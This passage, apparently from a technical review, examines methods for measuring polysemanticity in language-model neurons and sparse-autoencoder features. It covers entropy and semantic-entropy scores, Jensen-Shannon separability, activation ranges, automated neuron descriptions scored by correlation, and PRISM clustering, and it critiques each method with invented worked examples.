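The lower entropy is also partly a result of the design, which lets each token activate only 64 of the 1,024 dimensions, or one in 16. Suppose each token in the vocabulary always activated the same 64 dimensions, chosen at random for that token. Each dimension would then respond to about 2,000 unrelated tokens. If all tokens were equally common, its entropy would be log 16 lower than that of a dimension equally active on all tokens. With natural logarithms that is 2.8, about the size of the drop in the early layers. The drop shows that particular tokens tend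 to activate particular dimensions, but those tokens need not have anything in common.

The TopK models were also weaker language models. In the larger 24-layer pair, the TopK model had a perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction error, so lower is better) of 11.6, compared with 9.3 for the other model. It scored 33% on ARC-Easy, an easy science test where guessing gives about 25%, while the other model scored 64%.

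### Word frequency and negative averages

The formula for μ_d divides by N, the size of the whole corpus, and not by the number of times that d occurs. This makes μ_d equal to the token's frequency multiplied by the unit's average activation on it, so common tokens get a larger share even if the unit doesn't prefer them. Here is an invented corpus with four tokens, where "the" makes up 70% of the text and each of the others 10%:

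| | Activation on "the" | On "cat", "runs" and "zinc" | Entropy, dividing by N | Entropy, dividing by each token's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 | 1 each | 1.36 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Unit B | 1 | 7 each | 2.00 bits | 1.78 bits |

Unit A responds equally to every token but looks selective, because most of its total activation falls on the most common word. Unit B barely responds to "the" but gets the highest possible entropy, because its strong activations on rare tokens exactly offset their rarity. Dividing each token's total activation by its count correctly ranks unit B as more selective than unit A.

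Takahashi and colleagues describe μ_d as a unit's mean response to a token. This would fit the corrected version, so their code may differ from the printed formula. A drawback of the correction is that the average for a token that occurs only twice is unreliable, so a researcher would have to leave out the rarest tokens or use a very large corpus.

A dimension of the residual stream can also be negative, and so can its average on a token. If a unit's averages on three tokens are 3, 1 and −2, they sum to 2, and the "shares" are 1.5, 0.5 and −1. These are not proportions, and entropy can't be calculated from them because the logarithm of −1 is not a real number. This mainly affects the standard model, because the TopK layers can use a function such as ReLU that removes negative values. The standard model's entropies presumably depend on an additional rule, such as taking absolute values or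 replacing negative averages with zero, and either rule could change the comparison between the two designs.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) avoids both problems by using a neuron's weights instead of its activations. The researchers score each token in the vocabulary by comparing the neuron's output vector w with the model's vector for that token. They then compute the kurtosis of these scores, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. High kurtosis means that the neuron strongly promotes or suppresses a few tokens.

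This study does concern feed-forward neurons. It examined neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that Hong and colleagues had already identified as having a single clear theme. The median neuron in this set had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. A neuron that promoted ten unrelated tokens would also have high kurtosis, so researchers can use the measure to choose which neurons to examine, but not to show that a neuron's tokens belong together.

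### Semantic entropy

To find out whether a unit's tokens are related in meaning, Takahashi and colleagues introduced another measure, semantic entropy. It has five steps:

1. Compute the unit's average activation on each token, and keep the tokens whose average exceeds a threshold (70% of the 99.9th percentile of the averages).
2. Take the embedding of each remaining token, which is the vector that represents it, and compute the cosine similarity for every pair. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
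3. Weight each pair by the product of the two tokens' frequencies in the corpus.
4. Sort the similarities into 1,000 narrow bins, and let p_i be the share of the total weight in bin i.
5. Compute the entropy, −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

Takahashi and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that the unit responds to a coherent set of tokens. However, the entropy in the last step depends on how varied the similarities are, not on how high they are. Here are three invented sets of tokens, with equal frequencies and with each pair of different tokens counted once:

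| Tokens | Similarities of the six pairs | Average similarity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Tuesday, Thursday, Friday | all 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| doctor, nurse, surgeon, hospital | 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.63 | 2.58 bits |
| walnut, treaty, modem, purple | all 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four unrelated words get the same score as the days of the week, because in each set all six similarities fall into one bin. The medical words are clearly related but get the worst score. Real similarities would never be exactly equal, but those between unrelated tokens can still vary less than those within a loose topic. Cosine similarities between random directions in 1,024 dimensions mostly lie within about 0.06 of zero, while related words may be anything from slightly to very similar.

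Token frequency affects this measure too. As written, the formula also pairs each token with itself, and each such pair has a similarity of 1. If one common token accounts for 90% of the occurrences of a unit's selected tokens, its pairing with itself gets 81% of the total weight, so the entropy is low whatever the other tokens are.

Takahashi and colleagues chose units with low semantic entropy in a TopK model and labelled them by hand from the tokens that activated them most strongly. They then added a constant to the units' activations while the model continued the phrase "Once upon a time". Raising a "number" unit filled the text with number words, and raising a "history" unit produced a passage about the Romans and Greeks. Raising the "work" unit produced text about a power plant and engines driving vehicles, which is closer to work in physics than to jobs. These examples show that some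 units with low semantic entropy can steer a model towards a theme. Showing that the score predicts this would require running the same test on units with high scores and comparing the success rates.

### Averaging the similarities instead

The simplest remedy is to average the similarities. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) does this for image models, averaging over every pair of different images and giving more weight to pairs that activate the unit strongly. An equally weighted average for each of the three sets of words ranks the days first, the medical words second and the unrelated words last.

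An average similarity still depends on which model produces the embeddings. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that random pairs of images have an average similarity of 0.52 with the image model CLIP but 0.07 with another, DINOv3. Units therefore score higher with CLIP even if they respond to the same images. A score of 0.5 would be no better than chance with CLIP but well above chance with DINOv3, so it is only meaningful when compared with the average for random pairs.

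Filus and Pokuciński avoid external embeddings by checking which other features of a sparse autoencoder are active on the same images. For each pair of images that activate a feature, they divide the number of features active on both by the number active on either, and average the results. In DINOv3, where the embeddings cause little distortion, this score mostly agrees with the average similarity (a rank correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 autoencoders). It works well for a feature that represents something like bird wings, which usually appear with beaks and feathers. But a feature for the colour red would be active on very different images and score poorly, despite having only one meaning.

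### Comparing whole distributions

All the measures so far reduce a unit's activity on a token or a kind of text to one number. For example, a neuron's activation might always be 3 on legal text and 6 on recipes. It fires on every token of both, so its context entropy, which is calculated from firing rates, is as high as possible. Yet anyone could tell from a single activation which kind of text it came from.

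The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures this. Let P_1, …, P_k be the distributions of the neuron's activation in k contexts, and let M be their average, the distribution one would see after picking a context at random. Then

JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(P_i)

where H is the Shannon entropy. H(M) is the uncertainty about the activation before one knows the context, and the average of the H(P_i) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the information that the context gives about the activation, which always equals the information that the activation gives about the context. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to log₂ k bits, when they don't overlap at all.

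For the neuron above, M puts half its weight on 3 and half on 6, so H(M) is 1 bit. The activation never varies within a context, so each P_i has zero entropy and the divergence is 1 bit. If the neuron had an activation of 3 on 80% of legal tokens and 6 on the rest, with the proportions reversed for recipes, H(M) would still be 1 bit, but each P_i would have an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the divergence would be 0.28 bits.

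This approach needs no threshold for firing and can handle negative activations, but it needs labelled contexts. With few examples, two samples from the same distribution look different by chance, so the divergence is too high on average, whereas context entropy is too low.

Shuffling the labels shows how large this effect is. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) does this for a closely related measure, the information that an activation gives about whether a particular concept is present. It also computes selectivity, which is that concept's share of the unit's information about all the concepts tested. Under 1% of units had significantly high values of both. The model was TabPFN, which makes predictions from tabular data (here, emergency department records), so this percentage can't be carried over to language models. Selectivity also depends on the list of concepts, and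 shorter lists tend to give higher values.

### Activation ranges

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied the distributions themselves. They used Llama-3.2-3B without further training, and versions of GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT already trained to classify texts. As concepts, they used the classes in five datasets, such as four news sections (AG News), six emotions, or 14 categories of encyclopedia article (DBpedia). Their units were dimensions of the hidden state, mostly in the second-to-last layer.

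For each class, Haider and colleagues ranked the dimensions by their average absolute activation and called the top 30% salient. In GPT-2, the salient sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, while two random selections would overlap by at most 30% on average. They take this as evidence of widespread polysemanticity. But the ranking doesn't compare one class with another, so the shared dimensions might respond to film reviews in general or be large on all text.

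The activations for a single class usually came close to a normal distribution. In Llama, between 91% and almost 100% of dimensions, depending on the dataset, had a cumulative distribution that differed from a normal one by at most 0.1. This is unsurprising for a dimension of the residual stream, which is a sum of contributions from many components, but it would be surprising for a feed-forward neuron whose activation is near zero on most tokens.

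Haider and colleagues emphasise that the curves for different classes overlap little, so that each class has its own range of activations. Their measurements support this much better for some models than for others. For every dimension and every pair of classes, they estimated how far the two distributions overlap:

| Model | Dataset | Pairs overlapping under 25% | Pairs overlapping over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
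| BERT | DBpedia | 86% | 4% |
| BERT | AG News | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-2 | DBpedia | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-2 | AG News | 23% | 24% |
| Llama | DBpedia | 27% | 24% |
| Llama | AG News | 18% | 28% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4% | 42% |

The separation is clearest in BERT, which had learned to distinguish exactly these classes. In Llama, heavy overlap is about as common as slight overlap on DBpedia, and more common on the other two datasets. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the classes overlap substantially in the early layers and begin to separate around layers 5 and 6.

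### Intervening on a range

If a class has its own range, a researcher should be able to suppress that class without disturbing the others. Haider and colleagues define the range as the average activation for the class plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, which covers 98.8% of a normal distribution. They then set a dimension to zero only when its activation falls inside the range for the target class, and compared this with setting the whole dimension to zero on every text. They did this to half of GPT-2's dimensions and 30% of Llama's. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

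| Model and dataset | Target class, whole dimension | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole dimension | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, AG News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
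| Llama, DBpedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

The range method harms the target class about as much and the other classes less. In GPT-2 the other classes lose little, but in Llama they still lose 48 to 66 points, as one would expect from the overlaps.

The range method also did less damage to Llama's predictions on ordinary text. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 7.0 to about 8.0, compared with between 11.6 and 12.8 when whole dimensions were zeroed. A gentler version, which shrinks an activation more the closer it is to the class average, raised perplexity by only 0.4 to 0.6 on DBpedia. Part of the advantage over zeroing whole dimensions comes from changing fewer activations. A fair control would zero an arbitrary range containing the same number of activations.

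These results show that the activation carries information about the class, but not that the dimension stores a separate concept in each range. Suppose a researcher used a perfect detector for sports articles and zeroed half of the model's dimensions only on the articles it flagged. Performance would drop on sports and stay the same on the other classes, whatever those dimensions represent. Intervening only within a range of activations works like a rough version of this detector, because the activation partly indicates the class.

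It is also unclear how the model could use the ranges. Later components read the residual stream mostly through dot products, in which an activation of 6 counts twice as much as an activation of 3. To treat 3 and 6 as different concepts, the model would need further processing, such as a later neuron that switches on between the two values, and little of the network remains after the second-to-last layer to do this.

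A dimension might instead represent a single quantity that varies by degree. Haider and colleagues describe a dimension in Llama that they associate with science and technology news. Articles near the middle of its range were about microchips, those near the top were more commercial (subscription plans and phone contracts), and some near the bottom touched on sport or world affairs. This fits their idea that neighbouring concepts occupy neighbouring ranges, but it also fits a single scale of how commercial a text is. The evidence is weak either way, because the language model that identified these themes had been given the class labels and each article's position in the range.

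### Separability in sparse autoencoders

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, turn the Jensen-Shannon divergence into a score between 0 and 1:

D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

A layer's separability is the average of D over all its units. They compared the residual stream dimensions of two base models, Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with the features of sparse autoencoders trained on those models. Their datasets included parts of speech and types of named entity as well as news, emotions and DBpedia. For Gemma, the table gives two autoencoders, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features:

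| Dataset | Gemma, dimensions | Gemma, 16k features | Gemma, 65k features | DeepSeek, dimensions | DeepSeek, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 | 0.367 | 0.597 |
| AG News | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 | 0.366 | 0.698 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 | 0.291 | 0.643 |
| DBpedia | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 | 0.436 | 0.718 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 | 0.325 | 0.698 |

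The features score higher in every case. The square root makes low scores look better than they are. On AG News, where the class carries 2 bits, a unit that scores 0.366 gives 0.27 bits of information about the class, and one that scores 0.709 gives about 1 bit.

Fereidouni and colleagues treat higher separability as higher monosemanticity, and argue that a neuron active for several concepts may still count as monosemantic if its activations for them are distinct. This departs from the usual definition, and it leads to odd results. Here are four invented units whose activation is constant within each news class:

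| Unit | World | Sports | Business | Science | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports only | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Sports and business | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| A level for each class | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Same on everything | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Under the formula alone, the unit that responds only to sports scores lower than the one that responds to sports and business, and a unit that responds to all four classes gets a perfect score. Fereidouni and colleagues correct the first case by setting D to 1 if all of a unit's activations belong to a single concept. But this rule would not apply to a sports unit that also fired on one business article in a thousand, and that unit would score about 0.64.

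The rule also favours autoencoders. The features of a sparse autoencoder are exactly zero on most text, while a dimension of the residual stream almost never is, so in practice only features can qualify. Rare features can qualify by chance, and a feature that fires on only one article always qualifies. The average feature is active 0.7% of the time in the smaller Gemma autoencoder, which has about 116 features active at a time, and 0.14% of the time in the larger one, which has 93. Some of the larger autoencoder's advantage could therefore come from having rarer features. Recomputing the scores with shuffled labels would show how much.

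Fereidouni and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that doesn't rely on this rule. For each concept, they took the 80 units with the highest average activation. They then divided the number of units selected for every concept by the number selected for at least one. For the four parts of speech, this share was about 38% among Gemma's dimensions and 18% among the features of the smaller autoencoder. This again suggests that concepts share fewer features than dimensions, though they still share a good deal.

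Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether separable units are easier to control. Their method multiplies each activation by 1 − π, where π is the probability that the text belongs to the target class, given that activation. If the target is sports, an activation typical only of sports texts shrinks almost to zero, while one equally common in all four classes keeps three quarters of its size. They measured success as the loss of accuracy on the target class minus the average loss on the others. For AG News in Gemma, this was 35 points using dimensions and 60 using the larger autoencoder's features. Across all the Gemma experiments, features did better in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they zeroed whole units instead, features did better in only 19 of 40, so the advantage depends on taking the level of activation into account.

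The method's side effects differed between the two models. For AG News in Gemma, it raised perplexity by 0.39 with dimensions and by 0.23 with the larger autoencoder's features. In DeepSeek, it raised perplexity by at most 0.27 with dimensions but by 1.3 to 7.1 with features, although the features allowed more selective control of the target class on four of the five datasets.

Separability and selective control were strongly correlated across models and datasets (r = 0.77 for the average of four methods that partially suppress activations). However, this correlation pools dimensions and features, and features generally score higher on both measures. That difference could produce much of the correlation even if the two measures were unrelated within each group.

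## Describing a neuron in words and testing the description

Entropy and separability depend on contexts or word lists that a researcher chooses in advance. A more direct approach is to write a short description of what makes a neuron fire, then check whether it predicts the neuron's activations on other text. If no short description predicts them, the neuron may be polysemantic. Since 2023, researchers have mostly used language models to write and test the descriptions.

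### Describe, predict and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard method. They studied GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI with 1.5 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to predict activations from them. The method has four steps for each neuron:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large number of text excerpts, each 64 tokens long, and collect those on which the neuron's activation is highest.
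2. Show the describer some of these excerpts, with the activation on each token rescaled to a number from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the predictor the description and some other excerpts, without the activations. It estimates the activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a:

score = Σ (s_i − s̄)(a_i − ā) / √(Σ (s_i − s̄)² × Σ (a_i − ā)²)

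s̄ and ā are the averages of s and a. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and about 0 if the description doesn't help predict them.

Most neurons rarely fire, so a random sample of text may contain no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore scored each description on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. The random excerpts were included so that descriptions that are too broad would score lower. Using top-activating excerpts makes the test easier for a polysemantic neuron, because they may all involve only one of its meanings.

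A high correlation doesn't show that the description captures the parts of the neuron's behavior that affect the model's output. Bills and colleagues also proposed a stricter test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. The test replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, measures how much the model's output changes, and compares this with the change from using the neuron's average activation instead. This takes too much compute to do for every neuron, but Bills and colleagues found that the correlation was a reasonable substitute, and that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

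### The scores in 2023

Bills and colleagues described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but the descriptions scored only 0.15 on average. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reported that just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 and that the "vast majority" of descriptions scored poorly.

The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives another figure as evidence that polysemantic neurons are common. Descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. This threshold is stricter than a score of 0.5, because the share of variance is the square of the correlation, and capturing more than half requires a score above about 0.71.

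Scores were lower in later layers. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) found that most of the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were in the first few layers. Scores also fell when Bills and colleagues studied larger models, and rose when they used a more capable model to write the descriptions. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, but theirs also scored poorly, as *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) points out. GPT-4's descriptions were often too broad.

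### High scores for wrong descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, counted roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and audited 300 of them. For each one, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for other text on which the neuron fired.

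The neurons fired on only 64% of the phrases that matched their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases they fired on matched those descriptions. One neuron, described as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" in a test sentence but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so some of the errors may involve very weak activations. A higher cut-off would probably have excluded some of the unrelated text, but also some of the phrases that matched.

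Huang and colleagues explain how a description with such errors can still score high. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error about "2001" lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the scored excerpts. The top-activating excerpts all contain "2000". If 0.1% of the corpus's excerpts contain "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does. The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score.

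They also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour as the descriptions suggest. For a neuron described as responding to years, they gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's activation with its value for a different year. If the neuron represented the year, the answer should have changed to match, but they found little or no such effect. This is weaker evidence against the descriptions, because a model may use many neurons to represent a year, so changing one might not alter the answer.

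### One unit, different datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had already found that top-activating texts can mislead. They studied dimensions of the final-layer vector that BERT uses to represent a sentence, not feed-forward neurons. For each dimension, they looked at the sentences that activated it most strongly in each of several datasets. A dimension often seemed to have one clear meaning within a dataset but a different one in another.

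An invented neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose it fires on three kinds of text, with little variation within each kind:

| Kind of text | Excerpts in the corpus | Activation | Share of the neuron's total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess commentary | 200 | 9 | 1.5% |
| Hotel reviews | 20,000 | 5 | 82.1% |
| Tax forms | 5,000 | 4 | 16.4% |

The neuron's 20 top-activating excerpts are all chess commentary, so it looks like a chess neuron, even though chess accounts for hardly any of its activity. With excerpts from a corpus of consumer websites without chess, it looks like a hotel neuron, and with excerpts from government documents, it looks like a tax neuron. A describer would produce a clear, specific description from each corpus, and that description would score well if the scored excerpts came from the same corpus and were mostly top-activating.

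Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to this narrowness of common datasets and partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Random directions looked just as meaningful as the individual dimensions. So a clear theme among a unit's top-activating texts is not evidence that the model uses the unit to represent that theme.

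The argument about geometry may apply less to feed-forward neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but the problem with top-activating texts applies to any unit. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that some feed-forward neurons with descriptions about the Bible also fired on unrelated text. It also reports that neurons important to a particular behaviour sometimes fired well below their highest activations, where their descriptions might not apply. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) criticises tests in which people judge descriptions, because these tests still typically use only the highest-activating inputs.

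### Ratings across the whole range of activations

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when they compared the neurons of their one-layer model with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They divided each unit's range of activations, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from all of them. One of the team, Adam Jermyn, rated the intervals without knowing which units were neurons. He first formed an interpretation of the unit from all its intervals and from the tokens it makes more likely, and then gave points as follows:

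| What he rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether the effects on tokens that fit are clearly separate in size from those on tokens that don't | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because a unit whose promoted tokens all fit can't also earn the single point for separation. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about what the typical neuron represented. The median for feature intervals was 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Even for features, the lower intervals fit the interpretation less well than the higher ones.

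The contrast is large, but it comes from one rater, who was also an author, and from a very small model. That model had only 512 neurons in a single layer, so its neurons may mix concepts more than those of a large model do. A rating of 0 also doesn't distinguish a neuron with four clear but unrelated meanings from one with no visible pattern.

Automated tests gave results in the same direction. Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude describe each unit and then predict its activations on 540 tokens, with half of the excerpts drawn from across the unit's activation range. Claude did much better for features than for neurons. It also used the descriptions to guess which tokens a unit makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

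### What a low score can mean

When a description predicts a neuron's activations badly, there are several possible explanations:

- The describer missed the pattern or worded it badly.
- The predictor failed to apply a good description.
- The texts were unrepresentative. For example, a neuron that responds to chess notation has no clear pattern in a corpus without chess.
- The texts share a regularity that neither people nor language models have recognised.
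- The neuron has several meanings, and the description covers only some of them.

Only the last of these is polysemanticity. To estimate how much it could lower a score, suppose a neuron is either on or off, is rarely on, and has m unrelated meanings that are equally common in the scored text. If the description covers one meaning perfectly and omits the others, and the predictor makes no mistakes, the correlation is about 1/√m, which is 0.71 for two meanings and 0.50 for four. A score of 0.15, the average for GPT-2 XL, would require about 44 meanings.

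This calculation suggests that polysemanticity alone is unlikely to explain such low scores, but it doesn't estimate how many meanings GPT-2 XL's neurons have, because real activations vary in strength and an average combines very different neurons. The correlation is also about 0.50 if a neuron has only one meaning but its description fits four times as many of the scored tokens as it should. So we can't tell from the score alone whether a neuron has four meanings or its description is four times too broad.

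An experiment by Bills and colleagues helps to separate the causes. A direction in a layer is a weighted combination of its neurons, and it has an activation just as a neuron does. They started with random directions in layer 10. For each one, they repeatedly had GPT-4 describe the direction, then adjusted it to match the predictions from that description. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer.

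GPT-4 could therefore describe some units and predict their activations well, so a general failure of the method doesn't explain the low scores for neurons. But the procedure selects directions for being easy to describe and predict. GPT-4 might still have failed on neurons with a single meaning that was harder to put into words.

### Better describers and better predictors

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, improved both parts of the method and applied it to all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They described each neuron's positive and negative poles separately, sampling 25 descriptions for each pole and keeping the one with the best score. They marked the strongly activating tokens in the text instead of listing a number beside every token. They also trained a small model to predict activations from descriptions. The whole process cost about $46 per 1,000 neurons.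 In 2023, having GPT-4 write one set of descriptions cost about $40 per 1,000 neurons, without any scoring. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* reports $200 for five sets.

For 100 randomly chosen neurons, a human expert wrote descriptions from the same excerpts and could revise them to improve the score. Choi and colleagues then scored both sets of descriptions on new text with two predictors:

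| Predictor | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, with instructions only | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Changing the predictor raised the average by 0.23 for the automated descriptions and by 0.21 for the human ones. Since the neurons were the same, at least this much of the shortfall with the untrained predictor was not due to polysemanticity. But part of the gain may be artificial. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained predictor can learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to people, and theirs was trained on descriptions from a similar describer. A person using the same descriptions might predict the activations less well.

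For some neurons, the choice of description also changes the score a great deal. Choi and colleagues give five descriptions of the positive activations of one neuron in layer 31. The texts that activate it most strongly include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a bug report, a message in Russian and an Italian passage about black holes. The description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01. Another, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ", scored 0.86. Most of the neuron's strong activations follow a single spelling pattern, though someone who compared the subjects of the texts would probably call it polysemantic.

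Such large improvements can't be typical. The average score rose quickly over the first few sampled descriptions and then much more slowly. The human expert did no better than the automated describer, so the describer is no longer obviously worse than people, though both could be missing the same regularities.

The difference between these averages and the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL may not come entirely from better methods, because the studied model and the texts also changed. When Choi and colleagues went back to the older way of presenting activations to the describer, their scores were lower than with their own format but still above 0.15. The pattern across layers also differed, with scores falling from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rising again. In some layers, including 14 to 18, the scores formed two clusters, one low and one high. These layers may contain two kinds of neuron, or the predictor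 may handle some kinds of pattern much better than others.

Newer describers also revise their descriptions. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of language model agents to write descriptions that can list several meanings, and then to reword each description in response to its score. Rewording raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in the three models tested, for example from 0.33 to 0.39 in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.52 to 0.62 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. The number of meanings stayed the same, so the gains came entirely from better wording. Most of the improvement came within five rounds.

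To measure how much polysemanticity lowers the scores, a researcher would have to compare the best single description with the best list of meanings, using the same predictor and new text.

A neuron can also look more polysemantic when a better model describes it. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of units in language models, has two descriptions of one neuron in GPT-2 Small. GPT-4-turbo described it as responding to "words that indicate personal names or locations", which sounds like one broad meaning. GPT-5 listed mentions of a particular basketball player, including his statistics, and sequences of repeated numerals or symbols. Neither description has a score. The two parts of GPT-5's description might be unrelated, or the neuron might respond to rows of numbers, including those in basketball statistics. A researcher could test this by giving the model another player's statistics, and then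 a passage that names the first player but contains no numbers.

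## Counting the separate meanings among a neuron's strongest activations

The score of a single description can't show how many meanings a neuron has, so several researchers try to separate the meanings first. Most of their methods have the same four steps:

1. Collect the texts on which the neuron is most active.
2. Turn each text into a vector, so that similar texts have similar vectors.
3. Divide the vectors into groups with a clustering algorithm.
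4. Count the groups, or measure how much they differ.

These methods define polysemanticity by what makes the neuron fire. Each step involves a choice that can change the number of meanings found, such as how strongly a text must activate the neuron to be included, or how many groups the algorithm may form.

### PRISM

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each neuron five descriptions instead of one. They run the model on 512-token excerpts of web text and compute the neuron's average activation on each. They then take 1,000 excerpts, spread evenly between the 99th percentile of average activation and the maximum. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, and the k-means algorithm divides the vectors into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 excerpts in each group that activate the neuron most, with the highest-activation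 tokens marked, and describes what the excerpts have in common.

The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the five descriptions, after the embedding model has turned them into vectors too. A low score means that the descriptions differ, which suggests a polysemantic neuron. Because there are always five groups, PRISM doesn't count meanings. Suppose two descriptions have a similarity of 0.9 if they express the same meaning and 0.3 if they don't:

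| Meanings | Descriptions of each meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4 and 1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2, 2 and 1 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 each | 0.30 |

The score falls as the number of meanings rises, but it also depends on how k-means happens to divide the excerpts.

A separate description score measures accuracy. Gemini writes ten new texts that fit a description, and Kopf and colleagues compare the neuron's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 unrelated texts. The score is the probability that a random text from the first set activates the neuron more than a random text from the second, so 0.5 is chance. They tested about 60 units in each of four models:

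| | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama-3.1-8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE features | Gemma SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method with one description | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the results for the best of five descriptions. With that description, 92% of the GPT-2 XL neurons were more active on the ten new texts than on the unrelated ones, compared with 29% of the GPT-2 Small SAE features. They conclude that neurons give more reliable interpretations than SAE features. However, the test may be harder for features, because a feature that responds to something rare can have zero activation on all ten new texts even if its description is right.

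Choosing the best of five also raises the score by itself. Kopf and colleagues varied the number of groups for the GPT-2 XL neurons, and in another test gave each neuron five descriptions written for other neurons:

| Descriptions | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 5, from other neurons | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The rise in score from 0.75 with one description to 0.85 with the best of five isn't evidence that the neurons have several meanings, because picking the best of five wrong descriptions raises the score by more, 0.13. The scores also depend heavily on which model writes the new texts. When Qwen3 32B wrote them instead of Gemini, the best-of-five score for GPT-2 XL fell from 0.85 to 0.58, still above the 0.54 for the older single descriptions.

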